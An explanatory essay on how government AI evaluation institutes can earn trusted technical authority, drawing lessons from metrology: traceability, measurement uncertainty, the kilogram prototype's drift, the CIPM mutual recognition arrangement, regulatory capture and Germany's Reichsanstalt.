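# How state AI evaluation bodies can build lasting technical authority over measurement

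## What technical authority over measurement means

State AI evaluation bodies are government institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, to find out what they can do and how they might cause harm. Britain founded the first in 2023, and other governments followed. Few of these institutes can compel a company to hand over a model, and fewer still can make it act on a bad result, so their influence depends largely on whether companies, ministers and outside scientists accept their findings. Governments have faced this problem before with electrical units, medicines, batteries and car exhausts, and AI evaluators are now borrowing the vocabulary of the public laboratories that dealt with it.

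### Orders and findings

Legal authority is the power to give orders. In the United States, for example, state law requires tests of the scales that grocery stores use for trade, and a weights and measures inspector can reject an inaccurate one. The shopkeeper must then stop using that scale, even if they think the inspector is mistaken.

A body has technical authority when others act on its findings because they cannot credibly dispute them, whether or not the law requires them to act. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, sends out the time over the internet to set computer clocks. *Measurement Services and the Role of an NMI* (Olthoff, 2024) reports about 100 billion requests a day from more than 500 million users. Ordinary computer owners have no legal duty to use NIST's time, but computers need to agree with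 one another. Anyone who suspected that NIST was off by a second could compare its signal with a navigation satellite's or with another country's clocks. These checks are easy and keep agreeing with NIST, so a challenge to its time would not be credible.

A single transaction often involves both kinds of authority. *Metrological Traceability*, a NIST guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, explains that NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It has no power over grocers. The state inspector does, but takes the values of the test weights from a chain of comparisons that ends at NIST.

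### From a shop scale to the kilogram

NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* follows that chain. An inspector loads the scale with field weights, typically of 1, 2 and 5 pounds, up to its full capacity, usually 30 pounds. Field weights wear and pick up moisture, so the state laboratory periodically compares them with a better set that it keeps on site. It compares that set with reference weights from NIST, which go back there from time to time for comparison with the national kilogram. The chain ended at a piece of platinum-iridium until 2019, when the kilogram was redefined in terms of a constant of nature.

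Each comparison is a calibration, a procedure that establishes, under specified conditions, how an instrument's readings or a weight's value relate to a more reliable standard.

Before a scale can help a shopper, someone has to decide what it should measure. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this the measurand, which is the exact quantity to be measured, including the conditions of measurement. For a bag of frozen shrimp, the measurand is the weight of the shrimp without the ice or packaging, and inspectors thaw random packages to check that shops count only the shrimp. Even with a perfect scale, a shop would overcharge customers if it weighed the ice too. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the field's standard dictionary, concludes that analysts must work out what they intend to measure and state it when they publish.

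No link in the chain is exact. Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value should lie, at a stated level of confidence, and it grows with each link. If the errors at two links are independent, their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so uncertainties of 3 and 4 milligrams combine to 5 milligrams. Whether the total matters depends on the use. An error of a hundredth of a pound costs a buyer less than a cent on bananas but $10 on truffles at $1,000 a pound, an example NIST uses.

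A result has traceability when an unbroken chain of documented comparisons links it to a recognised reference. The international definition, in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* (the JCGM is the joint committee that maintains the metrologists' dictionary), adds that each calibration in the chain contributes to the uncertainty. Only results can be traceable, not laboratories or instruments, even instruments that NIST has calibrated. According to Possolo and colleagues, the supplier of a result must document the chain, and the user must judge whether the claim of traceability holds. The definition also includes a warning that a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose.

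Weights are an easy case because mass has a unit. Chemists who measure lead in water also need a reference material, a stable sample with an agreed value. NIST sells a lead solution with a certified concentration. If a laboratory measures the solution and misses the certified value by more than the uncertainties allow, something in its procedure is wrong. In some fields, a sample or procedure replaces the unit. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) includes two examples, the hardness of metal on the Rockwell C scale, which is a number that refers to a procedure, and the amount of a certain hormone in blood plasma, which is a number that refers to a World Health Organization sample.

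A national metrology institute heads each country's chain and keeps its primary measurement standards. In the United States this is NIST, and in Britain it is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Nearly 9,000 American mammography facilities trace their radiation doses to a single NIST radiation physics laboratory, according to NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?*. The institutes check one another through interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and publish how far their results differ. *The Silent Benefactor* (Brown and Brewer, 2025) gives two reasons why the system so rarely fails its users. Many countries keep their own version of each standard, so no single laboratory is indispensable, and the national laboratories usually measure far more finely than their customers need. Brown and Brewer are both metrologists at NPL, but the failures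 they could find support their view. The famous "measurement errors", such as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, came from people mixing up units.

### Measuring an AI model

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do if someone pressures it. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and report the share of tasks the model got right.

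Such a score is a count, and a count needs both a margin of error and a standard for what is being counted. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. Their statistical model gives a margin of about 8 either way, because another smear of the same blood would give a different number. The count also requires a standard for what a neutrophil is, which no system of units supplies. Suppose an AI model answers 140 of 200 benchmark questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a larger pool. The standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n), with p = 0.7 and n = 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 76% around the score of 70%. That interval accounts only for the random choice of questions, and leaves out the effects of their wording, mistakes in the marking and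 how the evaluator ran the model.

The counterpart of defining a neutrophil is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model may pass a medical examination because it can reason about patients, or because the questions and answers were in its training data. Evaluators guard against the second possibility with held-out data, test material kept secret from developers so that nobody can tune a product to it. In July 2026, NIST began a programme of this kind, which grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

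Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. A model asked once to find a security flaw in a program may fail, but may succeed when given a debugger, fifty attempts and more computing time. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did too little to draw it out, and a company unhappy with a high score can object that no real user would go to such lengths. Evaluators can address both problems by including the elicitation conditions in the definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured.

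Measurement becomes harder when people are part of the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance with a public comment period ending 22 February 2027 ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it. A figure for uplift means little until the evaluator says who the participants were, how long they had and what other help they could use.

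AI ability does not yet have a unit or an agreed reference model that could serve as a standard weight. An AI score is most like a Rockwell hardness number, which has meaning only together with its procedure. NPL, the British laboratory, argues in its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that uncertainty, traceability and standard data sets can all carry over to AI, and that an independent institute can work with competing companies in a way no competitor could. NPL is recommending its own services here, but it admits that metrological rigour is slow while AI development is fast, and that the institutes have far less money and far fewer staff than the large technology companies.

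Evaluators also need access to the models they test. A road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, but an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers, so the evaluator must ask the developer for access. This pre-deployment access matters because a finding can still change the product or stop its release. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies. Having to ask also gives the developer leverage over the evaluator, because the developer can refuse the next request.

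As of December 2026, the best-known state institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre inside NIST that has changed its name twice. The European Commission's AI Office, unlike both, has legal powers over developers. Britain coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

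### Capture

A body can measure well and still lose its standing if people suspect that someone else decides what it reports. A public body is captured when its findings or priorities are bent towards the interests of those it measures or those who control it. Discussions of capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

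Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Businesses can profit from the state's power to coerce when it keeps out new competitors, holds back substitute products or keeps prices up. Voters at large would reject many of these favours if they voted on each one, but that would be far too burdensome, so they leave the matter to representatives.

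Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good and where rail hauls were too long for trucks to compete. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that interests shaped the truck rules, but a weak basis for a claim about regulation in general. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine at Stigler's own university, praised the article but said that he "overclaims".

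A measurement body gives out no licences or subsidies, so the theory needs adjusting. The industry it measures may want a flattering number, a method that its products pass, or silence. Established firms may also welcome a test so expensive that small rivals cannot afford it, which is another form of Stigler's barrier to entry. To get what they want, firms can offer money, access, data or the prospect of a job.

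Political superiors are a separate source of pressure, because they control the budget, the appointments and often the decision to publish. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might change or disappear in deference to the technology industry, in which case the industry would be applying the pressure through politicians. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. Some of the tension is openly part of official policy. NIST (2026) announced in February that its AI centre would use the International Network to advocate both for US interests and for "gold-standard measurement science", which may sometimes conflict.

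Outsiders notice pressure from other government agencies least. A security service may want a weakness left in a standard, or a trade ministry may want a rival country's product to score badly. These agencies have expertise that the measurement body lacks, and they can make their requests in confidence.

### Why people believe official numbers

Two historical studies explain how public bodies come to be believed at all, and they give different advice.

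Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when others distrust their judgement. One of his central cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps developed ever more detailed rules for adding up a project's costs and benefits. The elite state engineers of nineteenth-century France also made calculations, but their standing was secure and they kept more discretion. In Porter's account, a number persuades because it seems to leave the official no choice, since anyone who followed the rule would have reached it.

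In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traced much of the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its reputation, meaning what different audiences believed about its abilities and whom it served. Scientists looked for technical skill, drug companies for fair procedure, politicians for protection of the public, and patients for speed. The agency's reputation rose sharply after one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. Companies then designed their trials around what they expected the FDA to accept, often going well beyond what the law required.

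Porter argues that a distrusted body gains credibility by giving up discretion, whereas Carpenter's FDA gained credibility through conspicuous acts of judgement, which then won it more discretion. An AI institute must choose between these approaches each time it tests a model. A fixed public procedure protects it from accusations of bias, but developers can tune their products to that procedure, and good elicitation needs judgement that has not yet been codified. An institute that relies on judgement needs a reputation first, and the same report may improve its reputation with scientists and damage it with a minister.

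Neither case is a close match for an AI evaluation body. The Corps was defending its own building projects, so its critics had a special reason to be suspicious. The FDA could keep a drug off the market, so it is hard to tell how much companies deferred out of respect and how much out of fear of the law. Bodies with little or no power to issue orders are a better test of technical authority.

### Four questions for any measurement body

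Four questions bring out the differences between such bodies, old and new.

- Who checks the body's results? NIST's time is hard to dispute because others can compare it with their own. Where only one laboratory can make the measurement, outsiders have to take its word.
- How does it obtain what it tests? It may buy products on the open market, demand them by law or depend on the maker's consent. Consent brings the risk that the maker will choose the sample, set conditions or withdraw.
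- Who fixes the method? This includes the measurand, the procedure and the rule for scoring. Makers often know most about the product and have the most to gain from a convenient test.
- Who could silence or buy it? The answer takes in whoever pays the body, appoints its head and decides whether a report comes out, as well as companies and agencies with something to offer in private.

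## The Metre Convention and checks between national laboratories

The chain of comparisons behind a shop scale ends at a national laboratory, which no higher authority can correct. In 1875, governments dealt with this problem by signing the Metre Convention, a treaty that set up a shared laboratory outside Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name). More than a century later, the national laboratories added a system for checking one another directly and publishing the results. The system has no legal force, but institutes from about a hundred countries and economies have agreed to accept its findings.

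### A shared bureau and forty cylinders

According to Olthoff, seventeen countries signed the treaty, including France, Germany, Russia and the United States but not Britain. Davis (2003) writes in *The SI unit of mass* that the bureau had to supply the members with standards of mass and length, look after a new international prototype of the kilogram, and organise periodic comparisons between the prototype and the members' copies. Under the treaty, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) supervises the bureau.

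The new kilogram had to match France's old one, a platinum cylinder from the end of the eighteenth century. Observers in Paris compared it with three new cylinders made of platinum and iridium, a harder alloy. After correcting for the buoyancy of the air, they found that the third cylinder had the same mass as the old one, so the CIPM adopted it as the international prototype in 1883. The old cylinder was less stable than they assumed. It lost about 430 micrograms between 1881 and 1939 (a microgram, or µg, is a billionth of a kilogram), and nobody knows how much it had lost before 1881.

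The bureau then ordered metal for 40 more cylinders. The makers adjusted each to within a milligram of the prototype, because a tighter tolerance was impractical, and the bureau measured the remaining difference with a standard uncertainty of about 3 µg. Each copy came with a certificate stating how much its mass differed from the prototype's, so the copies did not have to be identical. In 1889 about 30 went to member countries by lot, which left them little room to complain that another country had received a better one. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes this as the first formal international comparison of mass and length standards.

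The prototype stayed in a vault at the bureau. The vault takes three keys to open, and the bureau's director, the president of the CIPM and the French national archives each hold one.

### Drift

Ten years after handing out the cylinders, the bureau invited members to send them back for checking. Between 1899 and 1911 it compared 25 of them with one another, without taking the prototype out of the vault. One was badly damaged, but only two of the others had changed by as much as 50 µg, about the mass of a fine grain of sand. Charles-Édouard Guillaume of the BIPM extrapolated from these results to predict that the kilogram would be stable to one part in 100 million for 10,000 years.

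That confidence lasted until 1939, when a comparison between the prototype and its six official copies first suggested that the prototype had lost some tens of micrograms. War interrupted the work. The bureau cleaned all the cylinders before resuming in 1946 but did not measure how much mass the cleaning removed, which made the 1939 result hard to interpret.

A full comparison between 1988 and 1992 used much better balances and tracked the effect of cleaning. Over a century, most of the copies kept at the bureau and many of the national ones had gained about 50 µg relative to the prototype. Twenty-two of the other 27 cylinders had become heavier relative to it. Weighing shows only the difference between two objects, so the copies might have gained mass or the prototype might have lost it. By definition the prototype weighed exactly one kilogram, whatever happened to its surface. Davis found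 no plausible mechanism for either change and could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together. The drift had stopped, still without explanation, when the bureau took the prototype out again in 2014 and found that the official copies had changed by only 1 µg on average relative to it since the previous comparison.

Metrologists solved the problem by replacing the cylinder with a new definition. Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. A laboratory can apply the definition with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force measured using the constant. It can also calculate the mass of the atoms in an almost perfect silicon sphere. In principle, any country can now make its own kilogram without access to the cylinder. Because the two methods have different weaknesses,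 comparing their results can reveal errors that comparing similar cylinders would miss.

The methods do not yet agree well enough. Eight measurements of the Planck constant in 2017 differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain, so the laboratories decided to base their calibrations on a shared average, called the consensus value, until agreement improves. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) gives the value in force since 1 March 2026, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. Laboratories must subtract 12 µg from any mass based on the old prototype.

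### How mutual recognition works

In October 1999, directors of national metrology institutes began signing the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) to give customs officers, safety regulators and others a reason to trust foreign calibration certificates. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) states that the arrangement is not a diplomatic treaty and creates no legal rights or obligations. An institute can leave with six months' notice.

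The work starts with a comparison between laboratories, called a key comparison. An international committee of specialists chooses measurements that test the main techniques in its field. The committee or the BIPM appoints a pilot laboratory, which writes a protocol covering the exact quantity, the procedure, the schedule and how participants must report their uncertainties. A travelling standard may go from one laboratory to the next, or each participant may send its own standard to the pilot. The pilot also checks whether the standards have changed on the way. According to Salzenstein and colleagues, participants then review a first draft of the report, including any results the pilot has marked as outliers. Once they agree on it, the committee reviews and approves it for publication.

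The pilot laboratory usually combines the results into a reference value. A laboratory's degree of equivalence is its deviation from that value, together with the uncertainty of the deviation at a 95% level of confidence. The arrangement's text states that the reference value is a close approximation to the truth but "not necessarily the best", and that a single participant's result may be closer.

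*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports the latest comparison of this kind for mass. Ten institutes made their own kilograms from the Planck constant and sent weights to the BIPM, and the organisers averaged the results of nine. They weighted each result by 1/u², where u is the laboratory's standard uncertainty, so halving u quadruples a laboratory's influence. Canada, the United States and Germany each received between 20% and 30% of the total weight in the average. Because a laboratory could gain influence by exaggerating its accuracy, the organisers admitted only laboratories with a peer-reviewed paper that supported an uncertainty close to the one they claimed.

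Comparisons cover only a small part of what an institute sells. For the rest, each institute declares its calibration and measurement capabilities, which state the uncertainty of the best service it normally offers customers. It must also run a quality system. Other institutes in its region review the claims, sometimes with a visit, and then reviewers from other regions examine them. The claims must be consistent with the comparison results. If an institute has a significant deviation that it cannot resolve, the deviation is noted in the public record, and the institute must either withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty.

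All of this goes into the key comparison database, which anyone can read free of charge. By 2016 it contained almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 capability claims (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation*, 2016). A foreign regulator can look up how far a laboratory's result was from the others without asking the laboratory.

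### When do two results agree?

Whether two results agree depends on how accurate each side claimed to be. Laboratories often use the normalised error, E_n:

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result and x_ref the reference value. U is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range with about 95% confidence. A laboratory passes if |E_n| ≤ 1. A larger value requires an investigation, according to *How to Calculate Normalized Error*, a guide by the consultancy ISO Budgets.

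Suppose a laboratory reports that a weight is 75 µg above its nominal mass, with U = 40 µg, and the reference value is 30 µg above nominal, with U = 30 µg. The difference is 45 µg and the combined uncertainty is √(40² + 30²) = 50 µg, so E_n = 45/50 = 0.9 and the laboratory passes. If it had claimed U = 20 µg for the same measurement, the combined uncertainty would have been about 36 µg and E_n about 1.25, so it would have failed.

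The plus sign in the formula is correct only if the laboratory did not help to set the reference value. If it did, its own result pulled the average closer, so the gap should be smaller. For contributors to a weighted average, Stock and colleagues therefore subtract the squared uncertainty of the reference value instead of adding it. In the example, the allowance would shrink to √(40² − 30²), or about 26 µg, and E_n would rise to 1.7.

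Their kilogram results show that passing depends on how large a deviation is relative to its uncertainty. The Swiss laboratory was furthest from the reference value, 40.4 µg below it, but the expanded uncertainty of that deviation was 107.5 µg, so it passed with a score of 0.38. Canada was only 20.2 µg above the reference value, but with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg it scored 1.02, just over the limit of 1. One narrow miss is unsurprising, because if ten laboratories state their uncertainties correctly and their results are independent, at least one will exceed a 95% limit about 40% of the time. The organisers also tested the results as a set with a chi-squared statistic, which measures the combined size of the deviations relative to their uncertainties. It came to 5.5, well below the limit of 16.9.

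A laboratory can pass the E_n test without showing much if it reports a large enough uncertainty. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, applied newer criteria to recent comparisons and found that some results that had passed the test were inconclusive.

### Publishing one's own errors

In March 2014 NIST reported that K20, the US national prototype kilogram, had measured 45 µg heavier at the BIPM in 2010 than in 1999 (Kubarych and Abbott, *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States*, 2014). Its check standard, a second cylinder, had gained 53 µg. NIST's own tests had missed the change because they compared its cylinders with one another, and these had shifted by nearly the same amount. NIST could not tell when the change had happened, so it could not correct its old certificates. It advised its most demanding customers to have their reference weights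 recalibrated.

Much of the problem probably lay at the BIPM, which rarely uses the prototype. For everyday calibrations it relied on working standards that it had last compared with the prototype in 1992. When it repeated the comparison in 2014, it found that its everyday kilogram was off by 35 µg. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, attributes the change to wear. The working standards had lost mass, so anything weighed against them appeared heavier than it was. CIPM (2015) recorded the error and stated that the BIPM would update certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards between 2003 and 2013. That period includes the 2010 measurement to which NIST had just asked its customers to recalibrate. The BIPM also began to weigh its standards less often and to reserve some of them for rare use.

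The kilogram comparison by Stock and colleagues reports two more problems with laboratories' results. Germany's national institute had discovered that its analysis underestimated the mass of the surface layer on its silicon spheres by about 14 µg, and it acknowledged that its 2019 and 2021 results had a similar error. The gap between the German and Canadian results shrank from 50 µg in 2021 to 28 µg, and the correction probably explains much of the improvement. China's institute had sent two weights whose results differed by 195 µg. Nobody found a clear cause, and the institute agreed to withdraw one of the weights. Letting a laboratory drop a bad result after everyone has seen it is generous, but the report prints the discarded figure, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

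Admissions like these build credibility because an outsider who sees only good results cannot tell a careful laboratory from a secretive one. If a laboratory has published embarrassing results, readers have some reason to think it would publish the next bad one too. Publishing a discrepancy also helps others find the fault. In a 2013 European trial, several laboratories that measured electrically charged particles in air underestimated their uncertainties. Salzenstein and colleagues describe how the participants looked for missing sources of error, and how many institutes did better in comparisons in 2017 and 2024.

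The evidence that candour won trust is indirect. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) reports that institutes from 94 countries and economies had signed the arrangement by April 2015, and BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) gives a figure of 102 for January 2021. The 35 µg error evidently did not drive members away, but they also had commercial reasons to stay.

Being open about the error also carried fairly little risk. Kubarych and Abbott expected the change to have little effect on laboratories below the top tier. An error of 35 µg per kilogram would cost even a buyer of truffles far less than a cent. An AI institute would have much more to lose by admitting that it had underestimated a dangerous ability, because the admission might reopen a decision to release a model.

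### What comparisons miss

Agreement between laboratories is weak evidence if they all depend on the same source. The *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (July 2014) compared steel kilograms from national laboratories and reported "good uniformity of world-wide mass dissemination". The weights agreed because the laboratories took their kilograms from the bureau, and many had inherited its 35 µg error. On average the weights were about 10 µg below the bureau's value, which in hindsight may have been a sign of the problem, and the report recommended more frequent calibration. But the full error appeared only through the bureau's weighings against the prototype, which were under way that same year and used a standard that was not part of the comparison. AI institutes that compare scores on one shared set of questions face the same risk, since a flaw in the questions would affect all their scores.

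Using different methods helps if they are independent. Three laboratories in the latest kilogram comparison used silicon spheres, but the one in Taiwan measured only the surface layer of its sphere and took the values for the core from Germany. Agreement between those two laboratories is therefore only weak evidence that the German values are right.

Institutes also choose whether to take part, and in the kilogram comparison each picked its own weights, so the results may show a laboratory's best work rather than its usual work. The people who plan the comparisons, review the capability claims and approve the reports mostly come from the laboratories under examination. They have the necessary expertise, but they also have reasons to be lenient with colleagues who will later review them. The public database limits this risk because outsiders can see the numbers. Membership rules also affect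 the results. The organisers left Taiwan's measurement out of the reference value because Taiwan is an associate rather than a full member, not because of any fault in the measurement.

The system grew slowly. In 1889 it covered mass and length. Four countries compared their electrical standards in 1910, the BIPM reported a comparison of clocks in 1927, and the arrangement for mutual recognition came 124 years after the treaty. Part of the delay arose because most members had no national laboratory when the treaty was signed. Germany founded its institute in 1887 and the United States in 1901. Brown and Brewer put the membership at more than 98% of the world economy, and note that cost often keeps out the remaining economies, which are mostly small.

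## The German Reichsanstalt and the electrical industry

Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (Imperial Physical-Technical Institute) opened in 1887 in the Berlin suburb of Charlottenburg as the first national metrology institute. It brought manufacturers' products into a laboratory, which the Metre Convention had not done, although it gave governments a shared kilogram. *About us*, a history page from the institute's successor, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), dates its first legal tasks to 1898, so for its first eleven years it depended on manufacturers who submitted their products voluntarily.

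### Siemens's gift

Werner Siemens had built the electrical company Siemens & Halske on contracts with the Prussian army and several European governments. He was also a good experimental physicist who had worked on defining the electrical units. In 1872 he joined the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and two others in asking Prussia to fund an institute for science and precision instruments. The Prussian Academy of Sciences flatly rejected the plan. The army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, revived it because he saw military uses for precision instruments, but the Prussian parliament delayed funding for a building for seven years (Huebener and Lübbig, in a 2008 anniversary issue of the journal of PTB, the institute's successor).

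Siemens tried again in 1883, arguing that German universities used their physics institutes almost entirely for teaching and that a country's industry could not lead unless its science did. In a petition they signed that June, he and Helmholtz added that some problems in precision engineering were so difficult and costly that no private company could profit from solving them (quoted in Kind, 2014, *Der Genius Loci*).

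Siemens also offered land, first to Prussia and then, in March 1884, to the imperial government. The deed he signed in November 1885 gave the empire 19,800 square metres, on condition that it pay for the building, equipment and upkeep. Carhart (1900), an American physicist who worked at the institution as a guest in 1899, reported in *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* that the land, buildings and equipment had come to about 4 million marks. Siemens's plot, valued at 500,000 marks, was an eighth of that.

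In 1884 Siemens also helped officials draw up the institute's tasks, budget and board membership. Two years later the Association of German Engineers objected that the institute would mainly serve Siemens's personal interests and that its technical section would study the wrong questions. The Reichstag's finance committee approved 160,000 marks for the technical section and nothing for physics. In March 1887 a newly elected Reichstag voted 700,000 marks for both, partly because of warnings about foreign competition.

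### Two sections and a board

Siemens pressed for Helmholtz, then Germany's most famous scientist, to become the first president. Helmholtz was in his mid-sixties and, according to his wife's letters, took the post to escape lectures and examinations. He held it from 1888 until his death in 1894, and his name attracted able physicists. One of them recalled feeling that he was at the front line of his science. Kind takes this recollection from the German edition of David Cahan's *An institute for an empire* (1989), the first scholarly study of the Reichsanstalt. The institute had 65 employees by the mid-1890s and 87 by 1899.

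The president ran the first section, which did physical research that needed more time and better equipment than a university could provide. A separate director ran the second section, which turned research into practical methods and tested and certified measuring instruments. Carl Hering, president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, visited in 1900 and estimated that the testing section had three times as many employees as the research section.

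The emperor appointed the governing board, and a senior official chaired it. Each year the Reichsanstalt's president gave the board a report, a work plan and a proposed budget. Later board members included physicists such as Max Planck and Albert Einstein, and engineers such as Oskar von Miller, who built power stations. The rules barred volunteer researchers from using the laboratory for private ends or to obtain patents.

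### What a certificate was worth

A hospital buying a thermometer cannot see whether it reads half a degree too high, and the maker's assurance is worth little because every maker gives one. Before 1887, manufacturers had no official body that could test and certify their products, as Hagen and Scheel (1906), in *Die Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt*, point out. Both men worked at the institute, but their count of what it tested in its first 18 years is precise enough to be useful:

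- 217,000 clinical thermometers, about two-thirds of all the items
- 30,000 other thermometers
- 50,000 safety plugs for steam boilers
- 5,000 thermocouples, which measure furnace temperatures electrically
- 3,500 electric lamps and 1,800 lamps burning gas, petroleum and other fuels
- 2,000 electricity meters and 1,800 other electrical instruments

They put the average at about 20,000 items a year and wrote that hardly anyone had expected so much testing. Carhart's list for 1899 adds up to about 24,000, not counting two thermometer stations that the Reichsanstalt supervised in Thuringia, a centre of German glassmaking. The one at Ilmenau had tested about 350,000 thermometers in ten years. The thermometer testing is the best evidence that certificates attracted makers, since the legal tasks of 1898 concerned only electricity.

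Testing was also cheap for customers. Fees brought in about 40,000 marks a year, or less than 2 marks an item at the 1899 volume, although a complicated instrument must have cost more to test than a thermometer. The fees covered only a quarter of the cost of the tests, but the government accepted the loss because certificates brought German instrument makers more foreign orders. Fees covered only about 12% of the institute's total spending, so it could risk offending a customer.

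Carhart had reason to praise the Reichsanstalt because he was lobbying for an American counterpart, and he gave no sales figures. But he did see foreign demand firsthand. On his first day there, staff consulted him about a large batch of electric lamps that the US Navy wanted calibrated. In the discussion of his paper, the engineer Samuel Sheldon described two American companies that made similar products. Each company's products were consistent to about 0.1%, but the two companies differed by about 2% because their reference standards did not match. A buyer would have needed a laboratory that both companies accepted to settle which was right.

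Makers were less keen on tests that would rank their products. Louis Bell, who chaired an American committee on lamp standards, told the same meeting that any system for rating lamps risked "a cat and dog row" among manufacturers. Manufacturers feared that a method might count against them, as an AI developer may fear a published score. A calibration certificate carries less risk because it states an instrument's error, which the user can then correct for. A maker could also choose not to submit poor thermometers, so the Reichsanstalt's figures are weak evidence of the quality of those it did not test.

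### From street lamps to Planck's constant

Cities and companies choosing between gas and electric light needed to know how much light a lamp gave for the energy it used. The Reichsanstalt's standard was the Hefner lamp, which burned amyl acetate with a small flame and which anyone could build from a specification. Its reddish light was hard to compare with the whiter light of an electric lamp. The optical laboratory therefore looked for a more dependable source of radiation, partly to judge lamps for Berlin's streets.

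The Reichsanstalt used a heated cavity with a small opening, which behaves almost like a blackbody, an ideal object that absorbs all the radiation that reaches it. A blackbody's radiation depends only on its temperature, whatever the cavity is made of, so two laboratories that heat their cavities to the same temperature should get the same light. By 1899 the researchers had confirmed Stefan's law, that total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. They tested it from 90 to 1,700 degrees above absolute zero, a range over which the radiation grows about 127,000-fold. They also measured how the energy was spread across the spectrum.

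Planck, a professor in Berlin, looked for a formula that fitted those measurements. The one he presented at the end of 1900 gives the energy per unit of volume and frequency, u, at frequency ν and absolute temperature T:

u(ν, T) = (8πhν³/c³) × 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. To derive the formula, Planck had to assume that matter exchanges energy with radiation in packets of size hν. This assumption became the starting point of quantum physics. The new constant h, now called the Planck constant, has defined the kilogram since 2019.

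The testing section benefited more directly. According to Hagen and Scheel, the radiation laws gave it a way to measure temperatures up to 2,000°C with easy-to-use instruments. It also tested optical pyrometers, which measure a furnace's temperature by its glow. The two sections often worked on the same problem in different ways, so the testing section checked customers' thermometers against a temperature scale that the institute's physicists had helped establish.

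Scientific fame probably helped too, but its effect is hard to isolate. Carhart reported that American scientists who had once looked to England for electrical standards now went to Germany. He wrote before Planck presented his formula, so the institute's reputation must have rested on earlier work, such as its thermometry and its standards of electrical resistance. Hering advised the United States to start with calibration and add research later, because calibration would be useful at once.

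### One volt for four countries

*Vorschläge zu gesetzlichen bestimmungen über elektrische maasseinheiten* contains the proposals the board drafted for Germany's legal electrical units and Dorn's report on the best value of the ohm. The law of June 1898 defined the ampere as the current that deposits 0.001118 grams of silver per second from a solution, and the volt as the voltage that drives one ampere through one ohm.

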